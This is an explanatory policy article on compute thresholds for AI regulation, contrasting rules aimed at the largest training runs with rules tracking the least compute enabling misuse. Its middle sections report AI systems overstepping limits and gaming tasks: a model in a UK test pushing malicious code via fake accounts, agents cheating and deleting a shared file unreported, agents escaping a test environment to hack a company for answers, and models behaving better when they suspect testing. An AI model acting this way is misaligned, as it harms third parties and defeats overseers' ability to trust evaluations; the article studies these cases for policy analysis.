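# Frontier ceilings and capability floors: how accident risk and misuse risk pull compute rules apart

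## Training compute, thresholds and the two kinds of risk

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", used to build and run it. Its supporters have two different dangers in mind. Some want to catch the most powerful models, because a new and dangerous ability will probably appear there first. Others want to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, away from the many people who might abuse it. Both groups end up writing a threshold into a rule, expressed as a number of arithmetic operations, but they need different thresholds. A threshold meant to catch the most powerful models has to sit near the largest amount of compute anyone uses, and it has to rise as the biggest developers use more. One meant to keep an ability out of many hands has to sit at the smallest amount that will produce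 the ability, which keeps falling as methods improve.

### Counting operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions were, and adjusts the parameters so that the next predictions are slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the model after training, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

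Both activities consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding, so engineers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one step of arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's careful comparison of American and European AI rules, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second where the laws mean a total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in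 a week at full speed.

For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Engineers call this the forward pass. To work out how each parameter should change, the computer then goes back through the same calculation in reverse, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, or four more operations per parameter. Inference needs only the forward pass, so:

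inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the training formula and apply it to several small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the same model to read and write a thousand tokens takes about 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly a ten-billionth as much. By these formulas, total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, here about ten trillion. That is not many for a model with hundreds of millions of users, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts lifetime inference compute for widely used systems at up to several orders of magnitude above training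 compute.

Both formulas are approximations for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for them the parameter count in the formulas should include only the active parameters.

There is less agreement about which compute to count than about how to calculate it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general text, because the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training and because later refinement usually adds only about one per cent to the compute used (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They wrote in 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successes, so their second reason is now weaker. The European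 Commission counts nearly everything that adds to a model's abilities before release. If a developer generates a hundred private practice examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all hundred counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments that taught the staff something, and the training of an older model whose outputs were used to train the new one. It accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, which matters little when the models in question differ by factors of ten and a hundred.

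### Why regulators count compute

Besides compute, AI development depends chiefly on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the one input a government can practically control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, thousands of them in one building draw enough power to be noticed, and a handful of companies control the key steps in designing and making them.

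Compute also suits legal rules because people can apply a compute threshold in advance. A developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data before training begins, so it can estimate the total compute then, whereas capability tests require a model to test. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also automatically spares universities, hobbyists and small firms. The Commission's assumptions about a newer Nvidia chip, the H100, at half its peak speed imply that ten thousand of them need a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations and nearly eight months to perform 10^26.

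Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to danger. Research on scaling laws has found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute grows. Models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and some abilities are dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these two links are correlations, which makes compute a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk. They defend it as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely, and they would base the choice of safeguards on that examination.

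A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, review or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

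Both thresholds apply to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the European rule, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's draft arrangements, and finds that none imposes any duty based on compute used for inference.

Nearly all of compute's advantages as a target for regulation apply only to large amounts of it. Clusters of ten thousand chips are expensive, conspicuous and rare, unlike clusters of ten. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and they list narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute among the limits of the approach. A rule for the biggest training runs therefore benefits from these advantages, but a rule that covers a dangerous ability as it becomes possible with ever smaller runs gradually loses them.

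### Accident and misuse

People usually sort harms from AI by whether anyone intended them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this split as already the prevailing one in the field. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, and their example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the system's help. Their examples are deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic video, audio or photographs, and the use of deepfakes in automated phishing, where a fraudster tricks people into giving up passwords or money.

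Compute rules aim at much bigger harms than these. California's SB 53 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. At that scale, the standard case of misuse is a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the standard case of an accident is a model that escapes its developer's control. SB 53 lists both. It also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which could be misuse or accidents, depending on whether someone started the model for that purpose. All the American state bills that CSIS compared cover weapons and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control.

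Intention separates misuse from accidents, so people can still bear a lot of blame for an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Nobody intended the death, so it counts as an accident, though the word seems too mild. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed much of the harm to competition and career pressure, and they proposed adding a "structural" perspective to those of accident and misuse. It covers cases that neither of the others explains well, such as a state that strikes first in a crisis because it fears that a rival's AI can find its hidden missiles. Compute thresholds do little to address such a case, and the debate over where to set them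 has mostly concerned accidents and misuse.

They note that someone thinking about accidents would want to change an engineer's patience, competence or caution, while someone thinking about misuse would want to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. This difference largely explains why the two concerns lead to different thresholds. Only a few companies employ the engineers who build the most capable systems, so a government could easily contact all of those companies. Malicious people are scattered and unknown, and a compute rule can affect only their access.

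### Frontier ceilings and capability floors

A frontier ceiling is any rule that applies to the largest training runs. Some proposals would cap those runs, but a rule that only requires the developer to file a report is also a frontier ceiling. A capability floor is the least compute someone needs to obtain a given dangerous capability at a given date. The two terms are labels for two aims. Neither is a legal term, and statutes use the terms "frontier models" and "systemic risk" instead.

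Ceilings and floors differ in kind as well as in height. A legislature can create a ceiling by passing a law, but a floor is a fact about the state of technology and exists regardless of the law. A government can only measure it, try to slow its fall, or set a legal threshold near it. Each capability also has its own floor. Help with designing a pathogen might require a huge general-purpose model, or it might come from a small specialised one. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* mentions models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts as a possible example of danger at low compute.

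Heim and Pilz also explain how the ceiling and the floor are connected. Dangerous capabilities generally appear first in the models of whoever spends the most on compute. Costs then fall, and actors with smaller budgets reach the same capability later, even if the leader never shares its model. Suppose that the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some years later 10^24 is enough. (These figures are invented.) A threshold just below 10^26 covers the first developer and gives the authorities some warning, but it misses the later ones, who train with a hundredth of the compute. A threshold just below 10^24 covers them, but it also covers a great many firms whose models pose no such danger, and the floor may have dropped again by the time the law is in force.

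Critics still object that compute thresholds cover harmless models. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. By his figures, the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models.

Accident risk tends to go with the ceiling and misuse risk with the floor, but the two overlap. A criminal would presumably prefer the best model available, so the frontier matters for misuse too, and Heim and Pilz expect the spread of dangerous capabilities to bring more accidents as well as more misuse. Still, the two risks pull in different directions even within a single statute. In the opening findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, the California legislature named both "malicious uses and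 malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk. It then set a frontier ceiling, aiming the law at the most advanced systems so as not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. It put off the question of the floor, though it conceded that models from those companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

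## The case for regulating the largest training runs

People who worry mainly about accidents tend to want governments to watch the largest training runs, and some want governments to stop them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system escapes human control depends on what the system can do and what it tends to do, whatever its users want.
2. New abilities appear first in the models of whoever spends the most on compute.
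3. Very large training runs are few, and outsiders can detect them before they finish.
4. Restraint is much harder once a model exists, because the model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a reason to regulate frontier models before their training ends. But recent tests give little support to the idea that the biggest models are the most prone to accidents, so the argument needs some revision.

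### Harm that nobody asked for

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can often trace a fault to the line that caused it. Nobody can do that with a model's parameters, or set them by hand to give the model a particular goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conclude that nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They most fear an accident in which an AI much smarter than people at every mental task permanently takes power from humanity, perhaps as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

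A much smaller loss of control happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. The conditions were looser than in ordinary use, because AISI had given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. But nobody at AISI wanted the model to attack a stranger, so checking the user's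 identity or motives would not have prevented the incident.

The attack required the ability to write malicious code and run several false identities, as well as a tendency to ignore the limits of the exercise. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on whether it also indicates how a model tends to behave.

### Who reaches a new ability first

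Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the reasoning about big spenders into a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. At current chip prices this buys a budget of b operations, and with current training methods the budget yields a performance of p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. As chips get cheaper and methods get better, the same investment buys higher performance. If every developer faces the same prices and knows the same methods, the one that invests most always has the highest performance. Suppose that some ability, "Capability X", appears once performance passes a certain level. The biggest investor reaches that level first, and the others reach it later.

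That conclusion depends on its assumptions, including that developers have equal access to chips and methods. They do not, but the inequalities mostly favour the leaders, who can hire the best researchers, keep their improvements secret and design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. The pattern breaks down where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have brought almost no benefit since then, so smaller developers could catch up.

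DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, fits the premise even though it took relatively little compute to train. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 had needed two years before, and still describe it as near the frontier. But R1 came out some months after OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that it resembled, and the premise allows for later models to catch up using less compute. R1 also shows that a leader's head start can be short.

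Pilz and colleagues make an exception for small specialised models like the viral-protein predictors mentioned earlier. The exception matters a great deal for misuse but much less for loss of control, because a program that only predicts how proteins behave does not make plans or open accounts on the internet.

The model can be used to predict who will probably reach a dangerous ability first, but not at how many operations. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while specific abilities can appear abruptly, so nobody can work out from the compute of a planned run which abilities it will produce. This is a better argument for a threshold that follows the leading developers than for one set at any particular number of operations.

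### How often models misbehave, and how badly

If larger models were also less controllable, the accident argument would be very strong. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published relevant results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of "reward hacking", or how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which it classes under loss of control. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

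The share of runs in which models cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models varied widely, with the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, while open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest.

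Since developers seldom publish their training compute, nobody can plot these rates against it. But the companies at the top of the table are among the leaders in capability, and "Flash" is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models. A rule for the largest training runs would mostly cover the models that cheat least, at least on this test.

The AISI paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined in AISI's cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate neither rose nor fell clearly with capability. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of 475 runs each, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the automated monitor misses some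 cheating. Its explanation for the lack of a clear trend is that cheating depends a good deal on the details of training, as well as on raw capability.

After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI rebuilt the situation as a simulation and replayed it with several models. In results it published in October 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is no safer in use.

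Suspecting a test is not much of an excuse for the older model either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

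How a model tends to behave depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a count of training operations does not measure that. On present evidence, someone who defends a frontier ceiling by claiming that bigger models misbehave more often is wrong.

A better defence concerns how bad an accident can be. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. Capability in the relevant areas is growing. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against targets with no planted weakness. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category.

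InternetUA describes an accident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. A weaker model might have been just as willing to cheat, but it would have failed to get in.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two did the same number of tasks, Astra would do more total harm only if its average cheat did more than 79 times as much damage. A factor of 79 does not seem very high when comparing a lost file with a break-in at a company. However, nobody has measured the difference in damage, and this rough calculation assumes that cheating rates on mild office tasks carry over to serious situations. There is some support for a link between mild cheating and serious misbehaviour. Cawley (2026) reports that view in the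 headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehaviour. But this evidence does not establish how to estimate the rate of one from the rate of the other.

A narrower version of the accident argument still holds. The frontier deserves special attention because the worst possible accident would probably happen there, even if the typical accident happens elsewhere.

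### Before and after the run

A frontier training run is hard to hide. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A run of that size also lasts for weeks or months. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that to hide a run, a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to its government about it, with a good chance of eventually being found out.

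This argument is more persuasive about companies than about governments. Barnett worries that states may keep chips in military data centres and refuse to let rivals inspect them. Training methods could also change, because researchers, including some at leading AI companies, are working on ways to spread one run over many separate clusters. If they succeed, a run could be enormous in total without being large in any one place.

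Barnett observes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on just a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Deleting a dangerous model would also be hard to verify, because training leaves many copies of the parameters on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer might delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

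People could also use a model that can do AI research to find better training methods without any large training run, and those methods would reduce the compute needed for the next dangerous model. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want governments to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control inference as well, which would mean monitoring many more chips and intruding on many more people.

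A government that acts before training cannot test the model, so it will sometimes forbid a harmless and useful one and never find out that it did. Scher and colleagues accept this, and concede that their plan would give up beneficial abilities and America's technological lead. Whether this trade-off is reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They consider a 10 per cent chance of human extinction sufficient to justify it, and say that many experts put the risk around there.

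### Thresholds that rise, stay put and fall

People who accept all this still propose quite different rules, and debates about "compute thresholds" often run them together.

The mildest proposal is a threshold for testing or reporting that rises with the frontier. Transformer's article, written when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, explains how it would work. A government sets the threshold above the compute of the current generation of models and below that expected of the next. Developers must test every model above it for dangerous abilities, so the threshold acts as the first filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. If the new generation proves harmless, the government raises the threshold again. The article covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, and explicitly sets aside whether thresholds should eventually fall because such abilities reach smaller models.

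A fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European AI Act or the 10^26 in California's SB 53, stays the same until someone amends the law, but its effect changes. As the leading developers use more compute, the threshold covers more and more of the companies behind them, which is roughly what David Sacks complained about in the American proposal. Meanwhile, better training methods make a model just under the threshold more capable every year. The same threshold can therefore be too strict for people who want to regulate only the frontier and too lax for people who want to limit what anyone can build.

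The strictest rule bans training above a compute limit that is lowered over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed such a ban in TIME magazine in March 2023, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause. *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all*, a forum post, reproduces the main passages. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a model and "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient algorithms. They would also need to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One commenter on the post replied that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 per cent.

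Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. The exemption is sensible if the worry is accidents, but biological models are among the last that someone worried about misuse would exempt.

Later proposals turned the idea into treaty text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues drafted a more detailed agreement, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need neither. The upper limit is below the compute used to train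 DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, said in August 2026 that people could keep using existing models, because those are not yet catastrophically dangerous, while governments would track chips and restrict some research to keep the ban effective. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model within the limit, governments would have to lower it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

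The table shows how quickly the rules diverge under the following assumptions. The testing threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and quadruples every year, which matches the long-run growth rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest training runs (a doubling about every six months). The ban threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of three every year, the slowest of Barnett's estimates.

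| Years from the start | Testing threshold that follows the frontier | Fixed threshold | Ban that holds ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The testing threshold starts at a hundred times the ban's compute limit and is about two million times that limit four years later, although both rules are meant to prevent accidents with unfamiliar models. People who trust testing want inspectors to concentrate on the newest models and stop checking kinds that have proved harmless, so the threshold rises. Others think testing comes too late and want nobody to reach an unfamiliar level of ability at all. Because better methods reach that level with less compute, the ban's limit falls.

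The choice between them depends on how much one trusts tests of a finished model. AISI's experience is not very reassuring. When its researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI identified the Mythos 5 attack only after the model had approached a real person. But AISI did identify the attack, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the replays, though it is unclear why.

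Governments could also slow frontier AI development without counting the operations in a training run. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring AI companies to spend, say, 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave less for building new models. Another of their options would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Eventually, they would most like a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, judged by independent assessors, though they admit this would be hard to do competently. Such rules could take account of how a developer trains its models, which a compute threshold cannot.

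A ban with a falling compute limit is also hard to confine to the frontier. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, these chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so at first they would pose little threat to the ban. After four years of threefold annual improvements, the limit would be 1.2 × 10^22, and the same chips could reach it in under three weeks. With sixtyfold annual improvements, this would happen in little more than a year. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They want to restrict research to prevent this. If those restrictions failed, a ban designed for a few giant data centres would have to cover the small, scattered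 machines that have always concerned people worried about misuse.

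## The case for tracking the least compute that makes misuse possible

People who worry mainly about misuse focus on the least compute that gives someone a dangerous ability. They argue that one willing person can be enough to cause serious harm, and that most such people have little money. A dangerous ability stays dangerous until defences catch up with it, while the compute needed to obtain it keeps falling. So a rule against misuse should keep lowering its compute threshold to match, whatever the leading developers are doing.

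Each premise is plausible for some kind of harm, but not all of them are plausible for the same kind. The premise that one person is enough fits biological weapons well but online fraud poorly, while the best evidence that a small budget is enough comes from fraud and hacking.

### Who could do it, and on what budget

If one attacker is enough, the number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person with a dangerous ability has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking with it in a given year. The chance of an attack that year is about 1 in 100,000 if ten people have the ability, and about 63 per cent if a million do.

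The premise holds best for pathogens, which spread by themselves. Puri (2026) observes in *Small models, big threats* that someone who used AI to design one might cause a catastrophe with very little compute. The damage from drone swarms or mass surveillance grows with the attacker's compute, so having little compute limits it. Fraud does most of its damage because there are so many offenders. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for losses to business-email scams in 2023. That is well above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the threshold applies to single incidents and the FBI's total covers many separate scams.

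The premise that most would-be attackers have little money rests largely on common sense, because it is hard to count them and harder to learn their budgets. There are far more individuals and gangs than governments. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that the cost and expertise needed to develop a biological weapon have been falling for nearly a century, so the trend began long before AI could have contributed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI hacking tools to reach a wider range of attackers, both state and non-state. States are the exception to the premise, and a rule aimed at small budgets would do little about them.

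The premise about defences explains why a testing threshold that rises with the frontier seems unsuited to misuse. A government can't stop worrying about a model that has proved dangerous just because a newer one has come out.

The last premise, that a given ability keeps getting cheaper to obtain, describes what Heim and Pilz call the access effect.

### Training, adapting and running

The compute needed to obtain an ability differs greatly depending on whether a person trains a capable model from scratch, adapts one that somebody else has trained, or only runs one. For a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, roughly the upper limit of what Puri calls "low-compute", the formulas for training and inference compute give the following figures. Times are for a single Nvidia A100 chip at half its peak speed.

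| What the person does | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 550 years |
| Adapts it with 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 32 hours |
| Runs it for a million tokens | 6 × 10^16 | about 6 minutes |

Memory limits would make adapting and running a model slower than this in practice, but the gaps are so large that the slowdown hardly matters. Adapting here means fine-tuning, a short period of further training on specialised material. Fine-tuning can specialise a general model and can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

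Publishing a model's parameters can suddenly reduce the compute needed to use an ability the model has, while the compute needed to train such a model falls gradually as methods improve. The capability floor is the lowest of the three amounts at the time, so once a published model has a dangerous ability, the compute an attacker would need to train one no longer matters much.

Existing compute thresholds apply only to training, so they can oblige a developer to act before it publishes a model, but they don't cover the people who later download and run it.

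### A lower threshold for biology

The clearest attempt to write a misuse threshold into policy was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023. The order, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, required developers to report to the government any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it "using primarily biological sequence data". These data are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. Models that learn from them can predict a protein's shape or design a new protein, mostly for medical research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct.

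Even a threshold one-thousandth as high as the general one covered very few models. Epoch AI collected data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models and found only one clearly above it, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B. Training its 100 billion parameters on a trillion protein tokens took 6 × 10^23 operations. Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed it fairly soon.

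Some later models exceeded the order's biological threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts the training compute of Evo 2, a DNA model from February 2025, at 2.25 × 10^24 operations. That is more than twenty times that threshold, but less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

A well-funded private group could train a model at the 10^23 level. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities could do it in under five months. But hardly anyone would need to, because the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's dataset are free to download. The reporting rule would therefore have given the government some advance notice of a published biology model, but would not have limited who used it afterwards.

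The word "primarily" also left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein databases. But most of the data were ordinary text, so the biological clause probably didn't apply. Epoch AI calculates that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on every known protein sequence, about seven billion, and its data would still be mostly non-biological.

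European law has a different gap. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* discusses ESM3-large, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. That exceeds the compute threshold in the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but under the Commission's guidelines a model must also generate language to be covered, and it is unclear whether protein sequences count as language.

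Training data may matter more than either number. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performs poorly on those viruses. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes regulating two groups of biological models: those trained on large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations, and those trained with less compute on especially sensitive data. The Johns Hopkins guide would have the US government test a very small number of biological models as if they were frontier systems. Most of the field has little to do with weapons, and programs that predict the properties of pathogens make up only a small part of the database in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

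### What beginners managed in a laboratory

A model that knows a lot of biology may still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

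Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The strongest result for AI was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

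So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models are better and people are getting better at using them. CSIS cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help.

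Still, these were the best models of their time, and they had no filters. If they didn't give a beginner this ability, then no model that anyone could buy or build in mid-2025 did, and the ability had no capability floor at that time. In that case, such models getting cheaper did no harm, at least where beginners were concerned.

Trained biologists might have got more out of the same models. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and an expert is more likely to notice. But there are fewer experts than beginners, so the chance that one of them attacks is lower. In biology, the misuse risk depends heavily on how much skill an attacker still needs, which a count of operations can't measure.

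### Fraud and hacking with downloaded models

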